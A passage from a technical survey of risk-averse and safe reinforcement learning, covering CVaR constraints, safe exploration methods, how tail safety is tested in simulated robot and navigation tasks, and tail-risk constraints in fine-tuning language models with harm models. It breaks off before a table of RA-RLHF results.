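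RACER's critics differ from SAC's in other ways too, so the comparison with SAC can't by itself show that caution made the difference. A test that varied RACER's tail fraction, $\alpha$, is more informative. At $\alpha=0.1$, RACER had far fewer failures during training than at $\alpha=1$, the risk-neutral setting, and its final policy was faster. At $\alpha=0.05$ and below, speed dropped sharply.

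The risk-averse objective seems to matter more for final speed than the exact number of crashes. In ablations, RACER without action limits had about 55% more failures in the two driving tasks, mostly early in training, but its final policy was no slower. Without epistemic uncertainty, it had even more failures, and lost speed on flat ground but not on bumpy ground. If fewer crashes made the final policy better, both changes should have made it worse.

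The driving task also suits a cautious agent. A rolled-over car earns no reward, so driving fast requires avoiding failures. The car can also speed up gradually, using what it learned at one speed to drive at the next. In GuardedMaze, an agent can't progress gradually like this, because it learns nothing about the longer path if it avoids both paths.

In other work, caution still reduces task performance. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several safe methods with Infoprop-Dyna, which ignores safety, on a cart that balances a pole and on a walking robot. Infoprop-Dyna consistently performed the task better than the safe methods.

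SHAPO, a method from Mani and colleagues, gives some support for the idea that training can be both safer and more productive. It applies pessimism to the policy's parameters instead of the critic's predictions. For each update, it finds a slightly different policy that scores worse on the current data, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original policy.

For a simple Gaussian policy, the method gives rare harmful actions more weight and rare good ones less. With Mani and colleagues' example setting, an action three standard deviations from the average gets about 30% more weight than usual if it turned out badly, and about 24% less if it turned out well. As a result, the agent quickly abandons unusual actions that did harm and is slow to adopt ones that worked.

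Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to existing on-policy algorithms and tested it on two Safety Gym tasks and two walking robots, with five seeds. In every case it raised the return, lowered the total cost during training, or did both. It also reduced the high end of the distribution of episode costs, though in one walking task the 95th-percentile cost still corresponded to a fall. The comparison favours SHAPO somewhat, because they tuned its two extra settings for each task but kept the original algorithms' settings fixed.

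### COX-Q: choosing a direction and a step length

RACER has no cost budget, so the designer can't specify how much harm is acceptable. COX-Q, the off-policy algorithm by Li and colleagues, applies a cost budget to data collection as well as to the final policy. Like ORAC, it shifts the target policy's average action before acting, but it restricts both the direction and the length of the shift.

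When the predicted cost is within budget, COX-Q moves in the direction that most increases an optimistic estimate of the reward. Otherwise, it first calculates the direction that increases reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. If this direction would raise the cost or lower the reward, COX-Q switches to the closest one that does neither.

Suppose a car is over its cost budget because it is close to a parked truck. Each unit of acceleration adds 2 to the predicted reward and 1 to the predicted cost, and each unit of steering away from the truck reduces the predicted cost by 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the first calculation gives 1.5 units of acceleration and 0.5 units of steering, which would raise the predicted cost by 1. If the policy is equally random in both actions, the closest acceptable direction is 1 unit of each. This still raises the predicted reward by 2 and leaves the predicted cost unchanged.

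The second control sets the length of the step. If the predicted mean cost is $\bar Q_c$, the discounted budget is $\bar d$, and each unit of movement adds $s>0$ to the cost, the step is

$$\eta^*=\min\Big(\eta_{\max},\;\frac{\bar d-\bar Q_c}{s}\Big)$$

as long as the cost is within budget. With a budget of 2.5, a predicted cost of 2 and an increase of 0.25 per unit, the longest permitted step is 2. If the cost is already over budget, COX-Q takes a full step when that would lower the cost and no step when it would raise it.

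COX-Q uses an optimistic estimate of the cost's CVaR to choose the direction, but uses the mean cost to set the step length. In the truck example, if the mean cost also stays the same in the chosen direction, the step is zero and the car follows its target policy. COX-Q can also shorten the maximum step $\eta_{\max}$ when recent costs have been over budget. None of these step-length rules accounts for the tail of the cost distribution, so exploration can stay within budget and still include an occasional episode with a very high cost.

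### Unsafe events on simulated roads

COX-Q's exploration raised training costs on the speed-limit tasks, as ORAC's did, but it kept them within the budget. Li and colleagues also tested COX-Q in SMARTS, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles react to the agent's car. The car had to overtake on a two-lane highway, or turn left at an intersection or T-junction without traffic lights. It earned reward for distance travelled and for reaching its goal. Colliding or leaving the road incurred a cost of 10 and ended the episode. The budget was only 0.01, so the policy was over budget throughout training.

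The table shows the number of collisions and off-road events during 512,000 training steps, and the number of collisions in 2,000 test episodes afterwards:

| Algorithm | Overtaking: training | Test | Intersection: training | Test | T-junction: training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 3,697 | 331 | 4,969 | 183 | 5,513 | 195 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,570 | 194 | 1,755 | 33 | 1,965 | 55 |
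| CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 739 | 23 | 1,675 | 36 |
| ORAC-style exploration | 3,215 | 97 | 3,589 | 18 | 3,837 | 28 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 1,123 | 12 | 1,794 | 21 |

COX-Q had 48% to 69% fewer unsafe events in training than ORAC-style exploration. Both used the same kind of critic, so the difference probably comes from how they explored. Their test collisions in the overtaking task look equal, but the ORAC-style car ran out of time in 887 of its 2,000 episodes, while COX-Q's car never did.

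CAL had fewer unsafe events than COX-Q during training in every scenario, but 70% to 90% more collisions in testing. Which is better depends on how long the final policy will be used. At the intersection, COX-Q had 384 more unsafe events in training, but its final policy had 10 fewer collisions and off-road events per 2,000 episodes, so it would take about 77,000 episodes of use to make up for the extra harm. The figure is about 16,000 episodes for the T-junction and about 2,700 for overtaking. If training takes place in a simulator, COX-Q is better from the first episode of use.

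These figures are rough because Li and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per scenario, with a single random seed. A second run could easily change a difference of ten events in 2,000 episodes. The training counts also leave out the first 5,120 steps, when the agent has had the least training. In these tests, Li and colleagues switched off the adjustment of the maximum step because costs were always over budget, and the adjustment would have ended exploration.

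COX-Q's controls rely on accurate cost predictions, but its predictions were too low early in training on the navigation tasks. The choice of direction was also rarely needed on those tasks, because reward and cost pulled in conflicting directions less than 10% of the time in the first 200,000 steps, and less than 2% of the time in PointPush1. Li and colleagues suggest combining COX-Q with a learned model of the environment, or with reachability analysis, which calculates the states from which an agent can still avoid danger.

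### Vetoing actions

Another approach checks each action the policy proposes, without changing it, before the agent acts. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to predict the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a robot falling over. The method requires a signal when a failure happens, but not a safe controller or advance knowledge of which states are unsafe.

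The critic is trained to overestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions. Besides fitting the critic to the data, training raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the replay buffer. These adjustments roughly cancel for actions the agent has often tried, but only the first applies to new actions, so their predicted risk goes up.

Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and compares the predicted risk with a threshold,

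$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V),$$

where $\chi$ is the acceptable probability of failure per episode and $\hat V$ is the recent failure rate. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\chi=0.03$ and a failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the agent has failed more often than $\chi$ allows, the threshold is negative and no action can pass.

In the implementation Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe, the agent draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk among those that meet the threshold, or the lowest of all if none does. Either way it takes the least risky of the 100, so the threshold doesn't affect the choice. The value of $\chi$ still affects the policy through a Lagrange multiplier.

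They prove that after each policy update, the probability of failure is, with high probability, at most

$$\chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate, $\delta$ limits how much the policy can change, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average effect of the new policy's actions on risk in any state. The last term can exceed 1, the largest possible probability. For example, it is about 1.4 when $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$. The bound is useful only if the critic overestimates enough to cancel this term.

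Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including mazes with traps, a robot arm pushing a block and a four-legged robot learning to walk. Failure rates in training were up to 50% lower than with earlier methods, and task performance was similar or better. A stricter $\chi$ reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with $\chi=0$, the agent failed quite a few times because the critic was inaccurate at first. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. For the walking robot, all the baseline methods started from a controller that could already stand.

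Stachowicz and Levine's safety critic, which also rejected risky actions, reduced failures by only 15% on flat ground and 27% on bumpy ground. They point out that the original version of this approach trains its critic beforehand on unsafe data, which they didn't have.

Once a safety critic starts to work, failures become rare and its training data fills up with safe steps, so it can forget how to recognize failure. To prevent this, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores safe and unsafe experience separately and draws a fixed share of each training batch from each. Its critic predicts the probability of staying safe over a limited number of future steps. The method filters actions using a CVaR of this prediction as a cautious score, and the critic's uncertainty can control how strongly the filter intervenes.

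### Starting from behaviour known to be safe

Designers who can't accept any failures in training have to supply prior knowledge, such as a second policy that takes over when the agent is at risk of failing. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses such a recovery policy, which must be trained beforehand, and a hand-designed distance measure.

Training the recovery policy can also cause falls, and *SafeExplorer* includes them in its totals. When all of those falls were counted toward a single training run, the total number of falls dropped by a factor of 21.3 for HalfCheetah, 2.0 for Ant and 2.8 for Go1, a four-legged robot. These factors rise if several runs share one recovery policy. After 16 million steps, the recovery policy for Go1 still intervened slightly, and keeping it available limited the robot's falls. All these results come from simulation.

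The agent can also begin with a policy that already works. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), a real race car started from a policy trained on a fixed dataset, then improved while meeting its safety constraint. With more pessimism, the car met constraints more reliably but had less room to explore.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) sets the stricter requirement that the agent never visit an unsafe state during training. The agent collects data only with a behaviour policy known to stay in safe states. This policy doesn't have to perform well, but it has to be random enough to try a range of safe actions. A designer can write it by hand, add randomness to an existing controller, or fit it to recordings of safe behaviour. In the last case, all learning takes place offline, because the fitted policy might still enter unsafe states.

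An agent that never sees danger can easily overestimate actions it hasn't tried. Lim and colleagues therefore train the critic towards

$$r+\gamma\,\nu\ln\sum_a\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s')\,e^{Q(s',a)/\nu},$$

where $\tilde\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy with a small probability added for every action, and $\nu$ sets how strongly learning stays close to it. The final policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\nu}$.

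Suppose the behaviour policy always takes an action worth 10, and the critic wrongly predicts 20 for an untried alternative that has a probability of 1% in $\tilde\pi_b$. Ordinary Q-learning would value the next state at 20. With $\nu=10$, the value is 10.2, and the final policy takes the untried action 2.7% of the time. With $\nu=1$, the value is 15.4, and the final policy takes the untried action 99.6% of the time. Safe data collection therefore doesn't guarantee a safe final policy, because under a weak penalty the agent can end up discovering the danger in actual use.

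Lim and colleagues tested the method on only two small problems, FrozenLake (a grid with 16 squares) and CartPole (a cart that balances a pole). On FrozenLake, the learned policy did better than the behaviour policy that had collected its data. On CartPole with two actions, it reached the best possible performance, while most of the other methods learned poorly or were unstable. When the actions were continuous and the algorithm had to estimate the behaviour policy from recordings, its value predictions became inaccurate and the final policy was too cautious to perform well.

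## Checking whether the worst episodes are within budget

Checking a finished policy's worst episodes requires a separate test after training, because the quantities used to guide training can't establish whether the policy is tail-safe. The cost critic predicts discounted costs from a single state and action, and the recent episodes used to set $\lambda$ come from slightly older policies that were still exploring.

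### A test for finished policies

Tetteh and Fleming run each trained policy for 100 complete episodes, with a new layout each time, and add up the costs of each episode without discounting. They then calculate the mean cost and the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$, which is the average cost of the ten costliest episodes. They also measure the return over the same episodes, because a policy can cut its costs by no longer doing the task. They use the same list of random seeds for every policy, so that none benefits from an easier set of layouts.

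During the test, the policy takes its average action instead of drawing one at random. This is appropriate if the agent will act the same way in use. If it will draw actions at random, it needs to be tested that way, since it may occasionally pick a worse action than its average one.

Each training run should be checked separately, because an average can hide a policy that is over budget. Tetteh and Fleming count a method as safe on a task only if every run produced a tail-safe policy. On the Hopper speed-limit task, PPO with a multiplier had an average CVaR of 18 over three runs, within the budget of 25, but at least one policy was over budget.

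The total cost incurred during training also needs to be reported separately, because testing the final policy doesn't measure it. Tetteh and Fleming's main results cover only finished policies.

In ordinary test episodes, the robot's sensors also work as they did in training. He et al. add a check for sensor error. For each state they examine, they calculate a range guaranteed to contain every action the policy could choose if each sensor reading were off by up to a fixed amount. The safety rate is the share of states in which this whole range stays within set safety margins. Their method, VIA, scored 99.1%. RCPO, which limits the average cost, scored 97.4%, even though its average cost was lower than VIA's.

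However, the safety rate can't replace a count of collisions. TD3 without any constraint had a safety rate of 98.4%, higher than RCPO's, even though it collided in 15% of runs and RCPO collided in only 4%.

### How little a tail estimate rests on

At $\alpha=0.1$, a test of 100 episodes estimates the CVaR from the ten with the highest costs. If one episode in ten costs more than 10 and the excess is exponentially distributed with a mean of 15, the true CVaR is 25. The standard error of the estimate from 100 episodes is about 6.5, so a result of 15 or 35 would not be surprising. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error falls to about 2. But 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each take a million steps, as many as Tetteh and Fleming used for most of their training runs.

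Rare accidents are harder to detect. In the earlier example of an accident that costs 1,000 and happens in 1% of episodes, the true CVaR is 100. But in 37% of tests with 100 episodes, no accident happens, so the estimated CVaR is 0.

The estimate also tends to be too low. The policy that costs 100 in 10% of episodes and nothing otherwise has a true CVaR of 100. If the test includes eight bad episodes, the estimate is 80, but if it includes twelve, the estimate is still only 100 because only the ten worst count. Over many tests, the estimates average about 88.

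The CVaR can vary widely between training runs, and more test episodes don't reduce that variation. In Tetteh and Fleming's three SAC-Lagrangian runs on HalfCheetah, the CVaR averaged 597 with a standard deviation of 425, so finding out what SAC-Lagrangian usually achieves there would require more training runs.

### Standard algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming first tested five standard algorithms that constrain only the mean cost. Three of them were SAC-Lagrangian, CPO and PPO with a multiplier. The others were TRPO with a multiplier, which is an older relative of PPO, and FOCOPS, which simplifies CPO's policy update. The budget was 25:

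| Task | Algorithm | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR as a multiple of the budget | Mean cost | Return | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO with a multiplier | 110 | 4.4 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 4.6 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 | 5.4 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 139 | 5.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO with a multiplier | 229 | 9.2 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
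| PointGoal2 | TRPO with a multiplier | 350 | 14.0 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 18.2 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 | 9.8 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO with a multiplier | 353 | 14.1 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |

None of these results is tail-safe, and most are too far over budget for sampling error to explain. Only CPO's is "safe on average", a phrase from the study's title. In the other eight rows the mean cost is also over budget, so checking the mean would have revealed the problem.

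A later test on PointPush1 is a better example of a mean that doesn't reflect the worst episodes. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76. At $\alpha=0.1$, CVaR can be at most ten times the mean, and it reaches that limit when the worst tenth of episodes accounts for all the cost. Here the ratio is 9.5, so the other 90% of episodes contributed about 5% of the total.

### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

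Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. Each run used different settings and a single random seed.

- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A critic predicts whether a violation lies ahead. In one version, the policy maximises return where the critic predicts that it can stay safe, and minimises the predicted danger everywhere else.
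- **Budget in the state (4 runs).** The agent observes what share of its budget is left. Once it has overspent, it receives a penalty at each step instead of the usual reward.
- **Multiplier driven by the tail (12 runs).** The critic predicts only the mean cost, but $\lambda$ responds to the last ten training episodes, either through their CVaR or through their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. With ten episodes and $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR is simply the cost of the worst one.
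- **Quantile critic (9 runs).** The 32-quantile critic described earlier sets the policy's penalty, and $\lambda$ responds to the CVaR of real episodes.

All four failed in the same way as the quantile critic. Stronger penalties reduced the agent's return, while the CVaR stayed far over budget and often rose. Among the methods with a multiplier, only those with $\lambda$ close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were also far over budget.

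An agent that earns no reward can still have very costly episodes, because if it drifts into a hazard and stays there, it incurs a cost at every remaining step. Tetteh and Fleming plotted cost over time for one policy per task. In the worst navigation episodes, cost built up over a substantial part of the episode. They suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task, so that penalizing cost also discourages progress, but they note that the experiment can't isolate the cause.

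### OQ-SAC and the speed-limit tasks

For a broader comparison, Tetteh and Fleming built OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC), a modified version of ORAC. It has three reward critics and three cost critics with 16 quantiles each. The policy's penalty is the average of the top four quantiles, so $\alpha$ is 0.25 in training but 0.1 in the test. While collecting data, OQ-SAC shifts each action slightly to raise the optimistic estimate of reward and lower the optimistic estimate of cost.

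OQ-SAC also keeps $\lambda$ fixed, at 20 to 30 for speed limits and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation, where rewards are much smaller. It therefore never uses the budget during training. Whether its policy meets the budget depends on how well the designer chose $\lambda$.

The table gives the mean return followed by the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$. Most results come from three training runs:

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO with a multiplier |
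|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant, speed limit | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d, speed limit | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 358 | −0.2 / 475 | 5.5 / 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 397 | −2.6 / 245 | 7.0 / 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 468 | −0.3 / 331 | 4.0 / 419 |
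| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 204 | 0.0 / 76 | 0.6 / 396 |

On the speed-limit tasks, OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run except one of the five runs on Walker2d. That run had a CVaR of 28.3, which sampling error could explain because it is close to the budget of 25. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d, and earned more reward than OQ-SAC on Ant. No algorithm was tail-safe on any navigation task.

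A stricter limit on the mean cost can be enough to control the tail. In runs with one seed, Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian with budgets of 25, 10 and 5 and tested every policy against a budget of 25. Training with a budget of 10 gave a tail-safe policy on HalfCheetah, with a return of 1,693, and training with a budget of 5 gave one on Hopper, with a return of 1,000. OQ-SAC's return was far higher on HalfCheetah and slightly lower on Hopper.

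A Gaussian version of WCSAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, though its return on Ant was −683, and it exceeded the budget on Walker2d and Hopper. The comparison with OQ-SAC is uneven because WCSAC normally adjusts $\lambda$ during training, but here $\lambda$ was fixed at 5, at most a quarter of what OQ-SAC used on the same tasks.

### What OQ-SAC's safety depended on

OQ-SAC didn't need either of its two main components to be tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper. One variant replaced the CVaR penalty with a penalty on the mean cost, another removed the optimistic shift, and both were tail-safe in all three runs on each task. On Hopper, their average returns were 1,246 and 1,162, compared with 877 for the full algorithm, although returns varied by about 400 to 550 between runs. The HalfCheetah returns aren't comparable because the full algorithm trained for only half as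 many steps there.

The result is weak evidence about optimism in general, because OQ-SAC shifts actions by only 3% of their maximum size, whereas ORAC's shift starts at four standard deviations of the policy. Tetteh and Fleming also never removed both components at once, and every variant kept the fixed multiplier. On HalfCheetah, $\lambda$ was 25 and the robot earned about 3 points of reward per step. A step over the speed limit therefore rarely earned enough reward to offset its penalty, whether the penalty used the mean or the tail.

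Tetteh and Fleming chose fixed multipliers after a single run on Ant with a multiplier that reacted to cost. That run reached a return of 2,715 after 688,000 training steps, but its final policy had a return of −628 and a CVaR of 6.1. They don't claim that fixed multipliers are better in general, and SAC-Lagrangian, which also adjusts its multiplier, did well on the same task.

### When safe episodes are also rewarding

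Tetteh and Fleming propose treating frequent episodes that are both within budget and high in return as a sign that the tail is controllable. In 200 test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget 100% of the time on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, and the median return of these safe episodes was above 2,900 on both tasks. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

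In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine success and safety in a similar way, by requiring a minimum probability that the agent reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. An agent that stays near its starting point fails this requirement even if it never incurs a cost. Pan and colleagues warn that an agent can end up doing this when it minimises cost and gets too little feedback about reaching the goal. Their requirement is stricter than a budget of 25, because a single unsafe step makes the episode a failure.

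For a policy that has already passed the test, Tetteh and Fleming's sign is partly true by definition. If more than ten of 100 episodes cost over 25, the ten worst all cost over 25, so their average cost is also over 25. A tail-safe policy therefore has at least 90 safe episodes, and if its mean return is high, most of those episodes probably have a high return too. The sign would be more useful if it could predict from an early or unsafe policy whether further training will succeed, but Tetteh and Fleming didn't test this.

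They did vary the number of hazards in PointGoal1, which normally has eight. They trained OQ-SAC once for each number, with $\lambda=0.06$:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

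The CVaR mostly rises with the number of hazards, but the run with two hazards is an exception. Its policy earned no reward and was within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but costs in the other six were so high that the CVaR was more than four times the budget. Each row comes from one run, so the exception could be a failed run, and the rest of the pattern could also be partly chance.

The run with one hazard suggests that the choice of $\lambda$ matters. The robot should be able to drive around a single circle, but it still went over budget in a tenth of its episodes. With $\lambda=0.06$, 41 unsafe steps count for roughly 2.5 points of reward in an episode that earns 28. Driving through the hazard may have gained more reward than that, in which case a higher $\lambda$ might have made this policy tail-safe.

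Tetteh and Fleming describe the link between safe, rewarding episodes and a controllable tail as an association, not a cause. Most results rest on three training runs. Every speed-limit task had at least one method that controlled the tail, and no navigation task did, so any other difference between the two kinds of task, such as a running robot's ability to slow down wherever it is, could explain the result equally well.

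### Why other experiments found safer navigation policies

Earlier experiments on navigation tasks had much better results. ORAC and WCSAC met a CVaR constraint on PointGoal1 in the tests by McCarthy and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues measured no cost at all on four navigation tasks. The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Tetteh and Fleming | McCarthy and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
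| Measure of cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.5 and 0.25 | mean |
| Test episodes per policy | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Episode budget | 25 | 10 | none, limit applies to single steps |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps | 400 longer steps | standard |
| Training steps | 1 million | 5 million | 5 to 10 million |

The difference in $\alpha$ removes part of the conflict with McCarthy and colleagues. CVaR never decreases as $\alpha$ falls, and since costs are never negative, the CVaR at 0.1 is at most 2.5 times the CVaR at 0.25. For ORAC and WCSAC on PointGoal1, the average CVaR at 0.25 was between 10.0 and 12.4, depending on the algorithm and the $\alpha$ used in training, so at 0.1 it must have been between 10 and 31. With a budget of 10, the average CVaR of these policies would almost certainly have failed Tetteh and Fleming's test.

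But they would have failed by much less. Their CVaR was at most 3.1 times the budget, while even the best standard algorithm in Tetteh and Fleming's tests on PointGoal1 reached 4.4 times. SAC-Lagrangian did about as badly in both studies. By the same calculation, its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ was between 3.1 and 7.8 times the budget in McCarthy and colleagues' test, and Tetteh and Fleming measured 4.6. The results therefore differ mainly in how much risk-averse training can improve on this baseline.

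A budget of 10 for 400 steps and a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps both allow 2.5% of steps to be unsafe, so the smaller budget doesn't explain the better results. The longer simulation steps could matter more, because the robot covers more ground in each step and can cross a hazard in fewer steps, at a lower cost. SAC-Lagrangian's return on PointGoal1 was also higher, at 35.1 in 400 steps compared with Tetteh and Fleming's 25.4 in 1,000 steps.

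McCarthy and colleagues' two-level method of calculating CVaR also helped. With $\alpha=0.5$, the CVaR on PointGoal1 was 9.0 using their method and 14.3 using WCSAC's original method. Tetteh and Fleming's quantile critic averages the top quantiles, as WCSAC's original method does, which may have contributed to their poor results.

Lee and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile. Their policy for the Goal task had no cost and a return of 13.6, while Tetteh and Fleming's PPO with a multiplier had a mean cost of 55 and a return of 10.2. The tasks seem to be the same, because plain PPO had a mean cost of 45 in Lee and colleagues' test, close to the 48 that Ji and colleagues measured on PointGoal1. Ten episodes are too few to judge one policy's worst episodes, but Lee and colleagues tested four policies on four tasks, with ten episodes each. If each policy had a 10% chance of a costly episode,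 the probability of seeing none in 40 episodes would be 1.5%.

Longer training is the most plausible explanation. Lee and colleagues trained for ten million steps on the Goal task, and the quantile version of WCSAC, which kept its CVaR within 25 on PointGoal at $\alpha=0.5$, trained for 4.5 million. A million steps may be enough for an agent to learn that hazards are costly but not to learn how to get past them. Running Tetteh and Fleming's test on policies trained for five or ten million steps would show whether this is right. Their results show only that the methods they tried failed after a million steps with the settings they chose, so these tasks may still have policies that are both tail-safe and rewarding.

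Other reports on safe navigation don't conflict with Tetteh and Fleming's results, because they don't measure the tail of the episode cost. Kim and colleagues count constraint violations, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* gives only the mean of 30 test episodes, so the worst tenth would be only three. On PointGoal1, its SAC-Lagrangian baseline had a mean cost of 20 and a return of 15, while Tetteh and Fleming's had a mean cost of 48 and a return of 25.4, so algorithms with the same name can reach quite different trade-offs between cost and return.

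### Symptoms and likely causes

Four patterns recur in these experiments, and each suggests something to check:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| λ is near zero, but real episodes are costly | The critic underestimates cost, and λ follows the critic | Compare the critic's predictions with the discounted costs of real episodes |
| Return is near zero, but the CVaR is high | The penalty discourages the task as a whole, and the robot still gets stuck in hazards | Plot cost over time in the worst episodes, then try a lower λ or longer training |
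| The mean cost is low, but the CVaR is high | The constraint covers only the mean, and a few episodes account for most of the cost | Sort the test episodes by cost and divide the CVaR by the mean |
| The final policy is safe, but training was costly | The constraint doesn't cover exploration, or λ started too low | Add up the cost of all training steps, including the earliest |

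## Tail-risk constraints in fine-tuning language models

The experiments so far mostly concern robots and vehicles, but researchers have also applied the same ideas to fine-tuning, the stage in which developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent text. The language model is the policy, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). An episode is usually one response to one prompt, though it can be a whole conversation.

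The cost comes from a harm model, a second network trained on human judgements to score how harmful a response is. It scores each response once, when the response is complete. Unlike the costs in the robot tasks, this score can be negative.

The distribution of costs depends on which prompts users send and which responses the model samples. The high-cost tail can therefore come from a few prompts that always get a harmful answer, or from a small chance of a harmful answer to every prompt.

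### How harmless answers offset harmful ones

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to fine-tune on human judgements, maximises a learned reward for helpfulness minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a separate harm model, trained to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. They wanted every response to score zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the mean score instead, using a Lagrange multiplier.

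Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds, with fresh human labels each time. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%.

A model can satisfy a constraint on its mean cost and still give harmful responses. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, which is below the limit of zero, although the second response is harmful. If every response cost either −10 or 5, up to two thirds of them could be harmful without violating the constraint. Nine responses at −10 would offset a single one at 90.

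Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". It makes a mean constraint weaker here than in the robot tasks, where costs are never negative and a mean budget of 25 therefore allows at most a quarter of episodes to cost 100 or more. Negative costs remove that limit, because a model can offset harmful answers by lowering the scores of answers that were already harmless.

### Penalising only positive costs

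Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$. The two responses above then count as 0 and 5, so the safe one no longer offsets the unsafe one. For safe responses, the algorithm only increases helpfulness, and for unsafe ones it weighs helpfulness against cost. The weight on cost rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response, up to a fixed maximum, and never falls.

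This penalty also limits the tail. Setting the threshold to zero in the threshold formula for CVaR gives $\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)]/\alpha$, which is an upper bound on the CVaR. If $\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)]$ is 0.1, the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is at most 1.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Model | Method | Mean cost | Safe, by the harm model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
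| Alpaca-7B | before training | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | before training | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's mean cost was well below zero, yet the harm model still rated 23% of its responses as harmful. RePO reduced this to 9%. It also slightly raised the helpfulness scores of both fine-tuned models, while Safe RLHF lowered them.

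### Training on the worst responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) presents RA-RLHF, a method that scores sampled responses with a fixed reward model and uses no separate cost. It first updates the policy on the whole batch of responses, then gradually shrinks the selection to the fraction $\alpha$ with the lowest returns, much like the schedule that Greenberg and colleagues used against blindness to success. With 100 responses per batch and $\alpha=0.2$, the last updates use the worst 20. Training starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so that good responses are common from the beginning.

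RA-RLHF takes the tail directly from these samples, without a distributional cost critic. Its critic predicts the mean return and also learns only from the selected responses.

In one task, the model had to continue a film review so that it sounded positive. In the other two, it had to continue Wikipedia discussion comments (Jigsaw) or web text (RealToxicityPrompts) without being toxic. The table shows average scores (higher is better) on the most difficult prompts, with the standard deviation over three training runs where available.

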